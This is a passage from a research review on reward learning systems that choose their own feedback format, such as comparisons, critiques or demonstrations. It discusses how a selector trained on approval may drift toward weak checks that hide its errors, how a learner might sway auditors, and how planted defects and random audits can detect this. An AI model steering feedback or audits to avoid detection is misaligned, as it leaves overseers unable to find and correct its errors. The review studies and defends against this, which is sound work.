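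Williams and Carroll used simulated users and models that are now two years old, so their experiment shows that training on approval can produce this behaviour, but not how common it is in current systems. In 2025, Tripathi and colleagues found that assertive or flattering rewording swayed judges far more often when they compared responses than when they scored each one separately. A model that had learned these tricks would therefore gain more from comparisons. But the researchers altered the responses themselves, so their tests do not show that a model would learn to seek out comparisons for this reason.

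Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a selector trained on approval picks the format of its own feedback. The closest is probably *Self-Regulated Interactive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer and Riezler, 2019), which adapted a translation system from general text to TED talks. Each time the system translated a German sentence into English, a neural network called the regulator chose how the system should learn from the translation. The regulator could request a full correction, ask someone to mark the correct parts, have the system train on its own output, or skip the sentence. The experiment used reference translations to simulate the human teacher.

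The regulator's reward was:

Reward = improvement in translation quality / (cost of the feedback + 1)

The researchers measured quality on separate sentences and human effort in typed characters and clicks, counting self-training and skipping as no effort. The regulator mostly chose the option that took the least effort, which was self-training when it could not skip sentences and skipping when it could.

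| | Improvement in BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality | Human effort |
|---|---|---|
| Full corrections only | 0.6 | 417,000 characters |
| Regulated feedback | 0.4 to 0.5 | Up to 23 times less |

This shows that a trained selector can move almost entirely to weak feedback when its reward favours such feedback. Here, the reward favoured self-training because it penalised corrections for the editing they required. One correction in the researchers' examples took 59 edits, so it would have had to improve the system 60 times as much as self-training to earn the same reward. The regulator could not gain by leaving errors undiscovered, because the quality score came from sentences whose reference translations it could not affect. Kreutzer and Riezler acknowledge that they may have penalised corrections too heavily and self-training too lightly.

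Weak feedback was not always worse. When the researchers moved the system to literary books, self-training alone scored 14.75 BLEU, compared with 14.53 for full corrections, possibly because the reference translations were less literal. A preference for weak feedback therefore doesn't by itself show that something has gone wrong.

### Giving the selector a separate objective

Designers can avoid the direct incentive by training or programming the selector to pursue something other than approval, as they generally do in robotics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes choosing the feedback type as a search for the highest expected information gain, and INQUIRE and GUIDE score their questions the same way. The incentive is more likely to arise when a single reward trains the whole system. A chatbot that learns from thumbs-up ratings may also learn from them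 whether to ask "Is this okay?" or "What is wrong with this?"

Scoring formats by information gain leaves approval out of the calculation, but the learner still computes that gain from its own beliefs, which may be wrong. A designer could instead use an audit, in which experts thoroughly inspect a random sample of outputs. The selector would earn a point for each error that its chosen format exposed and the experts confirmed.

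The audit has to carry enough weight in the selector's reward. In the invented example, each extra error a format exposes means exactly one fewer approval. If the selector earns one point for each exposed error and one for each approval, comparisons and critiques earn it the same reward. It chooses critiques only if an exposed error earns more than an approval.

If the selector trains on the audit results, it could also gain by influencing which outputs the experts inspect or what they notice. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) separates the true reward, which researchers use only to evaluate a learner, from the feedback the learner trains on. In its simulated world, the distance between two blocks records the feedback, and the learner can push the blocks. Its mathematical model also allows the learner to send queries, and the distortion in the feedback can depend on the query.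 Audit results become feedback in this sense when the selector trains on them.

Giving the selector a separate objective also leaves the rest of the system unchanged. If the part that writes the outputs still trains on approval, it may learn to make errors that critiques miss. For example, if the share of errors that critiques expose falls from 60 to 20 per cent, approval could rise from 82 to 94 per cent even though the system makes as many errors as before. Critiques may still be the best format available to the selector, but they have become a weak check. If both parts share a neural network, training on approval could also change how the system picks formats.

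Another option is to keep approval as the reward but always base it on the same check. A designer could train a model to predict whether each output would win approval after a critique, and reward the system according to that prediction, whichever format it chose. Choosing a comparison would then no longer raise its reward directly. This resembles the counterfactual learner, whose goal was what the mother would have said, and Carey and colleagues' recommender, which was rewarded for predicted clicks.

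The prediction model would still need regular critiques to stay accurate, and the system must not be able to choose which outputs receive them. Carey and colleagues also warn that removing an incentive on one variable achieves little if another variable is a proxy for it. For instance, if the model predicts approval partly from how confident an output sounds, the system can raise its predicted approval by sounding confident.

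Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers would therefore have to decide in advance what counts as a critique and whose critique matters. They may need to change the reference check later to correct a bad choice, but if they keep the power to do so, the system could gain by influencing how they use it.

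## Who should hold the choice of format

The designer can fix the order of formats in advance, the person can choose, or the learner can propose a format that the person is free to refuse. Any of these avoids giving sole control to a learner that might gain from weak checks. They draw on different knowledge, because the person knows best what they want and the learner has a record of where its estimates are uncertain.

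| Who picks the format | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The designer, in advance | The learner cannot drift toward weak checks | The order cannot adapt to the task or the person |
| The person | The choice is itself evidence about what they want | People overlook gaps in what the learner knows |
| The learner | It can ask about whatever it is most uncertain about | A wrong model of the person, or a bad incentive, distorts the choice |
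| The learner proposes and the person can refuse | The person can block questions that waste their time | People may refuse the demanding formats |

A fixed order of formats, such as DemPref's demonstrations followed by comparisons, is easy to inspect. But the best order can differ between tasks, as it did in Anand and Saisubramanian's simulations.

### What the person's choice reveals

Someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected its route gives evidence about both options. Jeon and colleagues call the choice between formats *meta-choice*, and model it with the same formula as choices within a format:

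P(format i | r) = exp(β₀ · average reward of format i) / Σ exp(β₀ · average reward of format j)

The average reward of a format is the reward, under r, of the behaviour that the person's answers in that format would lead to, weighted by how likely each answer is. The number β₀ measures how reliably the person picks the better format. The sum runs over every format on offer. The learner multiplies the probability of the person choosing a format by the probability of their answer.

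Jeon and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated grid with a goal and some lava, where a simulated person could correct the robot or switch it off. In one layout every correction crossed the lava, so switching off was the better choice. A learner that took the choice of format into account became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the answer. In another layout a correction was better, and the first learner inferred more about the importance of the goal because the person could have stopped the robot and did not. The two learners did equally well when β₀ was zero, and the first learner's advantage grew as β₀ rose.

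The learner also has to know whether the person chooses formats sensibly. In a test with 50 random reward functions, Jeon and colleagues let the learner assume values of β₀ from 0 to 10. When the simulated person picked formats at random, assuming otherwise led to badly wrong beliefs and high regret. When the true value was 2.5, 5 or 7.5, a wrong assumption hardly changed the learner's beliefs. They recommend ignoring meta-choice for people who pick formats poorly.

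People may also pick a format because it is easy. Jeon and colleagues mention that someone might avoid a difficult format unless it would be particularly informative, but their model does not include effort. For example, someone who gives a thumbs-down instead of a written critique may just be busy.

If the learner picks the format, this evidence disappears, because the learner's choice does not depend on the true reward function. To see how much that matters, suppose a robot's planned route to a goal crosses lava, as does every possible correction. Reaching the goal is worth 1 point, stopping is worth 0, and the lava is equally likely to be harmless or to take away 2 points. The person can either answer "Stop or carry on?" or correct the route. With β set to 2 for answers within a format, the expected information is as follows.

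| Who picks the format | Expected information |
|---|---|
| The person, at random (β₀ = 0) | 0.24 bits |
| The person, fairly reliably (β₀ = 2) | 0.42 bits |
| The person, very reliably (β₀ = 10) | 0.76 bits |
| The learner | 0.47 bits |

The learner always asks "Stop or carry on?" because corrections that all cross the lava would give it no information about the lava. This works better than letting a fairly reliable person choose the format, but not better than letting a very reliable person choose. The figures assume that the learner knows β₀, which it would have to estimate in practice.

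### Sharing control with a robot that asks questions

Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, studied how real teachers share control. They had 24 people teach the humanoid robot Simon concepts such as "house", which was a pink triangle above a square of any colour. The person arranged two paper shapes and told Simon whether they made a house, or tested Simon by asking. In the baseline, Simon never asked for anything. In the other three modes, it could request a particular new arrangement:

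- after every example the person labelled;
- only after an uninformative example, or once more than 80 per cent of the possible arrangements had nothing left to teach it;
- only when the person said, "Do you have any questions?"

The experimenter told everyone that they did not have to do what Simon asked.

When the robot Simon asked no questions, only 6 of the 24 people taught the concept exactly, and on average they overestimated how much it had learned, which can lead a teacher to stop too early. Cakmak and colleagues found that all three questioning modes produced significantly better results than asking no questions, with no significant difference between the modes. *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots* (Cakmak, 2012) lists incomplete teaching and poor examples as the main problems when a robot gives its teacher no guidance.

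Two thirds of the participants, when asked to choose between the two modes with occasional questions, preferred to give permission first. The other third preferred to let Simon decide when to ask, which they found more balanced and less effort. A weakness of requiring permission was that some people forgot to invite questions.

People complied with the largest share of Simon's requests when it asked after every example, although Cakmak and colleagues had expected that share to be larger when it asked less often. One likely reason is that Simon could request a change to only one shape at a time, so it sometimes had to request an uninformative arrangement on the way to an informative one. These uninformative requests made up a larger share of the total when it asked less often. When Simon decided when to ask, most of the requests that people declined were uninformative. Some participants had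 recognized such requests by testing Simon on the arrangement it requested and hearing it give the right answer. Asking after every example led people to decline a larger share of the informative requests. Cakmak and colleagues also suspect that teachers who took control early were reluctant to give it up later.

Cakmak and Thomaz later cited this study against constant questions, but its results are more mixed. Some participants felt bombarded, but on average people rated the constant questioner more enjoyable to teach than the silent robot, and considered it the easiest of the four to teach. They rated it 4.46 on a scale from 1 (the teacher had complete control) to 7 (Simon had complete control), which is close to an equal share.

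The study supports giving people a right to refuse, since participants often refused questions that were not worth answering. But every request was in the same format, so nobody had to decide whether to refuse a demonstration and offer a click instead. Each mode was also paired with its own concept, and some participants judged a mode's ease by how intuitive they found the concept.

### A teacher who knows the answer

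Machine teaching studies the ideal version of letting the person choose. A teacher who already knows the right answer selects the smallest set of lessons that will lead a learner to it. Larian and colleagues apply this to reward learning with a method called hierarchical set cover optimal teaching, in which the teacher selects both the environments and the feedback:

1. The teacher lists every fact that feedback could establish in any training environment. Each fact says that one movement is at least as good as another.
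2. It picks the environment that would establish the most facts, then the one that would add the most new facts, and continues until the selected environments cover the whole list.
3. Within those environments, it picks individual pieces of feedback in the same way.

The experiment used 50 generated environments in each of two simulated domains, a plain grid and a grid with lava, and kept ten in each for testing. It compared the careful teacher with one that gave the same number of pieces of feedback, chosen at random. The careful teacher covered every fact on its list, while the random teacher covered only a small fraction. The careful teacher's learner then behaved perfectly in the unseen plain-grid environments with any of the four formats, and came close on the lava grid.

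The careful teacher used somewhat fewer environments, averaging 4.9 instead of 6.2 for demonstrations and 8.9 instead of 11.0 for emergency stops. For corrections on the lava grid, it averaged 6.9 instead of 7.0, so most of the benefit there must have come from which environments and feedback it selected rather than how many environments it used.

Larian and colleagues also let the teacher combine demonstrations with one other format, and the results were again nearly perfect. Single formats had already done so well that these tests could show little about whether choosing between formats helps. The method does not account for how long each piece of feedback takes to give, which favours demonstrations.

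A human teacher could not follow these steps because they require the true reward function in a form the program can compute with. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work. Their results show what a perfectly informed teacher could achieve. Simon's teachers knew the concept exactly, but they mostly failed to convey it without the robot's questions.

### Choosing whom to ask

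A learner may also have to choose whom to ask. A specialist's answer may be more reliable than a crowdworker's but cost more, much as a demonstration can be more informative than a click but take more effort. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) call this problem the Hidden Utility Bandit in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*. In an ordinary bandit problem, a program repeatedly picks among options and sees the reward from each choice. Here, the program either takes an option without seeing the reward or asks one teacher to compare two items. Each teacher has their own β and price, and asking also means giving up whatever the program could have earned on that step.

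In the main example, a program recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors which kinds of paper are more relevant. One answers at random (β = 0), one almost at random (β = 0.01), and one almost perfectly (β = 50). A less accurate professor can be more useful than the most accurate one. Suppose benchmark papers are worth 5 points and theory papers 1. If application papers are worth 8, ICLR is the best conference, with a score of 6.6 to ICML's 5.6. If they are worth 6, ICML is the best, with 5.2 to ICLR's 5.0. The three kinds rank in the same order in both cases, so the accurate professor gives the same answers. If a professor makes more mistakes when two kinds are close in value, the program can estimate the gap from how often the mistakes occur.

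This needs the right amount of noise in people's answers. The second professor would choose application papers over benchmark papers 50.75 per cent of the time in one case and 50.25 per cent in the other, and it would take about 40,000 answers to tell these rates apart. With a β of 0.5, about 20 answers would be enough. The same applies to formats, since a format in which people never make mistakes can hide how strongly they care.

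Freedman and colleagues ran 20 versions of this problem, 25 times each, for 1,000 steps. A program that planned ahead when to ask and whom to ask earned the most and learned the values most accurately. When it could choose when to ask but was assigned a professor at random, it typically failed to identify the best conference. The comparison with fixed schedules is less convincing, because those schedules learned from the second professor. A schedule that used the third might have closed much of the gap.

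The program needs an estimate of each teacher's reliability. Freedman and colleagues show that it can get one by asking every teacher the same question repeatedly and counting mistakes. This method requires knowing which item is better but not by how much, so it requires less information than the calibration questions of Ghosal and colleagues. However, it estimates only how reliable the teachers are relative to one another.

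In a second example, the "teachers" are tests for COVID-19: a symptom survey at $1.20, an antigen test at $42 and a PCR test at $62. The planning program identified the most effective of the simulated vaccines with few expensive tests. A program that assigned vaccines at random and never tested anyone did not identify the best vaccine, but it scored slightly higher, probably because it avoided the cost of testing. Including the cost of questions in a learner's score can therefore favor a learner that asks none.

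### Limits on the learner's choice

A designer can guard against this by setting a minimum quota, such as one critique in every five questions. The quota stops the learner from relying entirely on easy formats. It also ensures that a learner that underrates critiques keeps collecting evidence about how reliable they are.

The drawback of such limits can be seen in the invented system whose outputs hide an error 30 per cent of the time. A comparison exposes 10 per cent of the errors, and a critique exposes 60 per cent. Suppose a critique takes as much effort as five comparisons.

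| Rule, per 100 outputs | Critiques | Effort, in comparisons | Errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 0 | 100 | 3 |
| Quota of 20 critiques, given only to sound outputs | 20 | 180 | 3 |
| Quota of 20 critiques, assigned at random | 20 | 180 | 6 |
| The same, but people refuse a quarter of them | 15 | 160 | 5.25 |
| Critiques required for 5 high-stakes outputs | 5 | 120 | 3.75 |
| Critiques only | 100 | 500 | 18 |

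If people will give only as much effort as 100 comparisons take, the critique quota reduces the number of questions from 100 to about 56. The quota achieves nothing if the learner requests critiques only for sound outputs, so something outside the learner has to choose which outputs are critiqued, as in a random audit.

A veto protects the person from a learner that asks for too many demonstrations, as Bullard and colleagues' program did. It does little against weak checks, because people have no obvious reason to refuse an easy question. They may well refuse demanding questions, as in the fourth row, where each refused critique becomes a comparison. If people refused a quarter of the requests for critiques, the system would have to make about 27 requests to get 20 critiques. The quota should count answers instead of requests, or the learner could meet it by asking when people are likely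 to refuse.

Of these limits, only the right to refuse has been tested with people, by Cakmak and colleagues, who used a single format. Raghavan and colleagues' text classifier used both of its formats in every round, which resembles a quota, but it had no freedom of choice for a quota to restrict. Freedman and colleagues proposed but did not test fairness constraints on how a learner distributes its questions, because biased estimates of reliability could lead it to neglect some groups of teachers.

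Lists of required formats are also only a proposal. Jeon and colleagues suggest that designers of safety-critical systems, such as autonomous cars, may need to constrain in advance how feedback can change the reward function. A list could be one such constraint. For example, the pouring robot might have to obtain a correction or a demonstration before it handles boiling water. In the table, requiring critiques for five of the 100 outputs adds a fifth to the total effort and raises the chance of exposing an error in those five from 10 to 60 per cent, but the other 95 still get only the weak check. The learner must not decide which cases belong on the list, because it could avoid the stronger check by classifying a case as routine. The designer could instead use a thermometer reading to determine when the robot needs the stronger check.

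## Testing a learner that picks its own feedback

Quotas and lists of required formats take people's time, so a designer needs evidence of how well a selector chooses without them. It makes sense to test first whether the selector helps at all, then whether its estimates are right, and then whether training pushes it toward weak checks.

### Simpler methods the selector has to beat

Researchers judge a new method against baselines, which are simpler ways of doing the same job. A format selector needs four kinds:

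- each format on its own;
- a format drawn at random for every query;
- a fixed order, such as one demonstration followed by comparisons;
- whichever format takes the least human effort.

Every baseline should choose its questions as carefully as the selector does and use the same amount of human time. Otherwise the selector may win because it asks better questions, as may have happened when Fitzgerald and colleagues compared INQUIRE with DemPref.

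The results of a random baseline can depend on how it draws its questions. Bullard and colleagues' baseline drew from all the possible questions instead of drawing a format first. Each turn offered one feature query, four requests for demonstrations and a label query for every object in view. With 55 objects in the packing task, the program had about a 40 per cent chance of asking about features within 30 questions. With 12 objects in the preparation task, the chance was about 84 per cent. This difference probably explains why random choice caught up with the fixed orders after about 30 questions in the preparation task but did no better than a single format in the packing task. A program that drew the format first would have asked about features almost immediately in both tasks.

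Random choice is also a strong baseline when the format is fixed and the learner chooses only the question. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters on comparisons judged by other models, picking the pairs either at random or with a rule based on the model's uncertainty. The rule gave no consistent improvement and made each round take about 20 times as long.

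Other results on whether careful selection beats random selection are mixed. According to *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), several established selection methods did worse than random selection because they picked good responses that were too similar in quality to learn from, while two newer methods did well. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares five methods with random versions of themselves. Three beat their random versions, one did not, and the paper's own method only matched its random version. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), careful selection clearly beat random selection.

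The strength of a random baseline also depends on the task, so a selector that beats random choice on one task may lose to it on another. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studied which situations to label with rewards when there are too many to label them all. In a world of two connected rooms, with a tenth of the situations labelled, random choice earned an average of 0.3 points, while four rules that were more elaborate earned none. Those rules mostly chose situations that came up often, so they missed rare but important ones such as the doorway. In a world with a cliff, with three tenths labelled, random choice scored −1,275 and the best rule scored −93.

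The baseline that takes the least effort can be hard to beat. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes COIL, a program for a robot that packs objects alongside a person. The robot can ask the person to teach it a skill, to say how they want an object handled, or to pack the object themselves. The researchers assigned a penalty of 80 to packing an object by hand and 50, 100 or 200 to teaching a skill.

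With 30 objects and the highest teaching cost, COIL had an average total cost of 2,099, while the three programs it was compared with had costs between 2,495 and 2,644. Asking the person to pack all 30 objects would have had a total cost of 2,400, so a robot that learned nothing would have beaten every program except COIL. The researchers did not include this baseline. In a simpler grid world with the lowest teaching cost, COIL and the other programs all had the same average cost, so a test with only one set of effort values could have missed COIL's advantage.

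### Results the learner does not compute

The most direct measure is how well the trained system performs on tasks not used in training. Merker and colleagues set aside a fifth of their 50,000 simulated movements, selected the 20 that the learned reward function rated highest, and scored them with the true reward function. Larian and colleagues went further and tested in new environments, which can expose mistakes that don't matter in the training environment.

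When researchers know the true reward function, they can also measure how far the learned one is from it. Fitzgerald and colleagues used the angle between the two sets of weights, which ignores differences in scale. The angle can be small even when the robot has made a serious mistake. If the true weights are 1 for a low pour and 0.1 for a slow one, and the robot learns 1 and −0.1, the angle is only 11 degrees. But when every available pour is equally low, the robot will choose the fastest, which is the worst. Metz and colleagues found the same problem with a simulated four-legged robot, whose learned rewards correlated strongly with the true ones but produced mediocre behaviour. Researchers therefore need to measure both the error in the learned reward and the quality of the behaviour it produces.

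A third measure is the number of errors people find per hour. In the invented system, where 30 per cent of outputs contain a hidden error, suppose a comparison takes one minute and a critique takes five. An hour of comparisons covers 60 outputs and exposes 1.8 errors on average, while an hour of critiques covers 12 outputs and exposes 2.2. If people also have to wait 45 seconds for each comparison to appear, as they did in DemPref's user study, comparisons expose only about one error an hour. A system that makes more errors gives people more to find, so researchers should compare selectors on the same set of outputs.

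Measuring time directly matters because better learning does not always mean less work for the teacher. *EgoAsk* (2026) makes this point about household robots that ask about people's belongings. In a study by Merker and colleagues, 12 people answered comparisons, 12 others guided a robot's arm by hand, and both groups rated their workload. The group answering comparisons reported far lower physical demand (3.8 against 31.7), but the difference in overall workload (17.4 against 24.2) was not statistically significant.

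The learner's own uncertainty, which the selector chooses formats to reduce, can be measured after every answer even when nobody knows the true reward function. But it only shows how confident the learner is, and a confident learner can be wrong. The pouring robot that overrates demonstrations, for example, becomes just as certain after a misleading demonstration as after a correct one. Judged by how much they reduce uncertainty, demonstrations look almost twice as good as comparisons, although on average they move the robot's estimate away from the true reward function.

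Merker and colleagues' simulations contain a similar case. In one version, the robot told the person to concentrate on a single neglected feature when comparing movements. The robot's estimate of that feature's weight became steadily more certain, but its performance on the test movements peaked early and then declined. The answers gave no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

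Outside measures can mislead too, particularly when a language model supplies them. When Oh and colleagues used a weak judge model, the trained models often won more than 90 per cent of comparisons with their earlier versions, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks could fall by more than 10 percentage points. Using several judges helps. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes a test with 1,000 new prompts, two separate judges and 50 repetitions. But two judges may share a weakness, so researchers should also include tasks whose answers a program can check.

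### Comparing predicted and actual gain

Expected information gain is a forecast, and researchers can check it for each format. If r* is the true reward function, the actual gain from an answer c is:

Actual gain = log₂ [ P(r* | c) / P(r*) ]

The actual gain is the change in the learner's probability for the true reward function, measured in bits. It is negative when the answer misleads the learner. The average actual gain equals the forecast gain when the learner's model of the person is right and the true reward functions in the test occur as often as the learner expects.

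For the pouring robot's demonstrations, the forecast gain is 0.53 bits and the average actual gain is −0.26 bits. Single answers vary a lot, but after 50 independent trials this gap would be nearly four times its standard error, too large to be chance. The designer could then lower β for demonstrations and leave the other formats alone.

The researchers should assign the format at random for these trials. A selector asks in the format with the highest estimate, so overestimates will be overrepresented among the queries it chooses. It may also never use a format it underrates, in which case nobody would discover the mistake.

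With real people, r* is usually unknown. Researchers can assign people a reward function, as Ghosal and colleagues did, or collect some test answers in advance and hide them from the learner. With hidden answers, the actual gain is the increase in the log probability that the learner gives to those answers, and the learner has to forecast that increase. This method also works when the person wants something that none of the candidate reward functions describes. The test answers should come in more than one format, because Bansal and colleagues found that the test format can favour one kind of training.

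Since bits are an imperfect guide to behaviour, it is worth measuring the gain in performance as well. Chaudhari and colleagues define the value of a reward label in this way, and the same subtraction works for an answer in any format:

Value of an answer = performance when trained with it − performance when trained without it

This requires training the system twice for every answer tested, so it suits small simulations better than large language models.

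Research on experimental design supports checking the forecasts. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) warns that choosing experiments by expected information gain can work poorly when the model is wrong. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) adds that in extreme cases such experiments can be counterproductive, as the pouring robot's demonstrations were.

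### Planting a defect

A selector with accurate forecasts may still come to favor weak checks if its reward depends on approval. To test for this, researchers can plant a defect that only one of two formats would reveal. Both formats should take the same effort, so that saving effort cannot explain a preference for either.

Suppose researchers set up a task in which every pour near the edge of the table spills. If the robot asks for approval ("Can I pour like this?"), the person says no. If it asks which of two spilling pours is better, the person picks one and the robot doesn't find out that both spill. Either answer takes one click. The researchers then train a selector to choose between the two questions, giving it a point whenever the person accepts or picks a pour, and record how often it asks for approval of pours near the edge.

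Requests for the revealing format may fall because the selector is avoiding detection, or because it has learned about the spill and no longer needs to ask. To distinguish these causes, the researchers need a control group of selectors that face the same defect but train on something other than approval, such as information gain. If requests fall from 50 to 30 per cent in the group trained on approval and from 50 to 45 per cent in the control group, the difference in reward accounts for 15 points of the first group's 20-point fall.

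The selector might also avoid approval queries for an unrelated reason. To rule this out, the researchers can reverse the roles of the formats in half of the runs. For example, they could plant an acceptable but needlessly slow pour, which the person would approve on its own but reject in a comparison with a faster one. A selector that avoids detection should ask for fewer comparisons in these runs.

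The researchers should count requests separately for outputs with and without the defect, because the selector might request the format that reveals the defect only for outputs that don't have it.

Testers also need several training runs in each group, because the queries within one run are not independent and results can differ widely between runs. When Oh and colleagues trained one small model on randomly chosen pairs, its benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.55 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 15.90, because some runs collapsed. If the developer normally trains several selectors and releases the most popular one, the test should include that step, because Krueger and colleagues found that this kind of selection can bring out an incentive that stays hidden in ordinary training.

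Passing shows only that the selector did not avoid this defect under these conditions, so developers should repeat the test as the system improves.

### Auditing at random

Planted defects cover only the problems that researchers have thought of, but random audits can find others. On a fixed share of queries, a separate program overrides the learner's choice of format and requests the most thorough check available. The program should decide at random whether to audit a query only after the learner has produced its output, so that the learner cannot prepare for an audit.

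The audits give an estimate of how many outputs are defective:

Estimated defect rate = (1 / N) · Σ Aᵢ · Dᵢ / pᵢ

Here N is the number of queries and pᵢ is the probability that the program audits query i. Aᵢ is 1 if the program audits query i, and Dᵢ is 1 if the output has a defect. Both are 0 otherwise. If the program audits each of 500 queries with probability 0.1 and finds one defect in the 50 it audits, that defect counts as ten, so the estimated defect rate is 10 out of 500, or 2 per cent.

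Dividing by pᵢ matters when the program audits some outputs more often than others. Suppose it audits 100 pours near the edge of the table with probability 0.4 and 400 other pours with probability 0.05, which comes to about 60 audits. It finds four defects near the edge and one elsewhere. Dividing five by 60 gives 8.3 per cent, which is misleading because the audits concentrated on risky pours. Dividing by pᵢ counts each defect near the edge as 2.5 and the other one as 20, for an estimated 30 defects in 500 pours, or 6 per cent.

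Statisticians have used this correction for some time. *UPAL* (2011) proves that such an estimate is right on average as long as every item has some chance of being selected. This condition fails if the learner can exempt an output from audits. The estimate can also be unstable, as with the single defect that counts as 20. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) presents weights that reduce this instability. According to *Active Testing* (2021), well-chosen selection probabilities can make the estimate more precise than uniform sampling does.

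The correction is for measuring the system and may not help train it. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains that choosing difficult examples makes a model's errors look more common than they are, while overfitting (memorising the training examples) makes them look rarer. The two biases partly cancel out, so removing only the first may not improve the model.

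Rarer defects take more audits to catch. If a defect occurs in a share d of outputs and an audit always reveals it, n audits find at least one case with probability 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. The table assumes that the program audits 10 per cent of queries.

| Share of outputs with the defect | Chance of catching it in 500 queries (50 audits) | Audits needed for a 95% chance | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
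| 1% | 39% | 299 | 2,990 |
| 2% | 64% | 149 | 1,490 |
| 5% | 92% | 59 | 590 |
| 10% | 99% | 29 | 290 |

If 50 audits find no defects, that is weak reassurance, because at 95 per cent confidence the defect rate could still be as high as 5.8 per cent. Measuring how common a defect is takes more audits than catching one. If the true rate is 2 per cent, an estimate from 50 audits has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

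It is optimistic to assume that an audit reveals any defect present. If the audits are critiques that expose only 60 per cent of defects, the chance of catching the 2 per cent defect in 500 queries falls from 64 to 45 per cent. Reaching a 95 per cent chance then takes 249 audits, or 2,490 queries, and the estimated defect rate will be 40 per cent too low on average. The researchers can measure the share of defects that audits miss by planting defects in some of the outputs they audit.

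If an audit takes as long as five ordinary checks, auditing a tenth of the queries increases the total work by 40 per cent. But it lets the designer compare the defects found by audits with those found through the learner's chosen formats. In the invented system, feedback from comparisons would reveal errors in 3 per cent of outputs, while perfect audits would find them in about 30 per cent. If this gap widens during training, the learner may be shifting toward formats that miss more defects.

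### What published evaluations have covered

Four evaluations of systems that choose among feedback formats show which of these steps researchers already take. The last covers the 2026 version of adaptive feedback selection, from *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*.

| | Bullard and colleagues | Fitzgerald and colleagues | Vats and colleagues | Anand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
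| Teacher | One of the researchers | Simulated | Simulated, plus a test with a real robot | Simulated, then real people |
| People recruited | None | None | None reported | 30, plus 22 in two pilot studies |
| Single formats | Demonstrations and labels | All | None | Demonstrations, in the main study |
| Random format | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fixed order | Three | One | No | No |
| Format with the least effort | Labels only, in effect | Approvals only, in effect | No | In simulation |
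| Outside measure of success | Accuracy on new images | Distance from true weights, task performance | Total cost, including penalties for mistakes | Penalties for side effects |
| Measure of human effort | Number of questions | Assigned prices | Assigned prices | Workload ratings |
| Test for drift | No | No | No | No |

All four studies measured success from outside the learner, but only Bullard and colleagues included a random baseline, and none measured how many errors people found per hour. The other three studies used simulated teachers that already exist, so adding a random baseline would take little work. The lack of drift tests is more understandable, because none of these selectors trained on approval and so they had no direct incentive to avoid being checked. A planted-defect test would be most informative for a chatbot that learns from its users' ratings how to ask for feedback.
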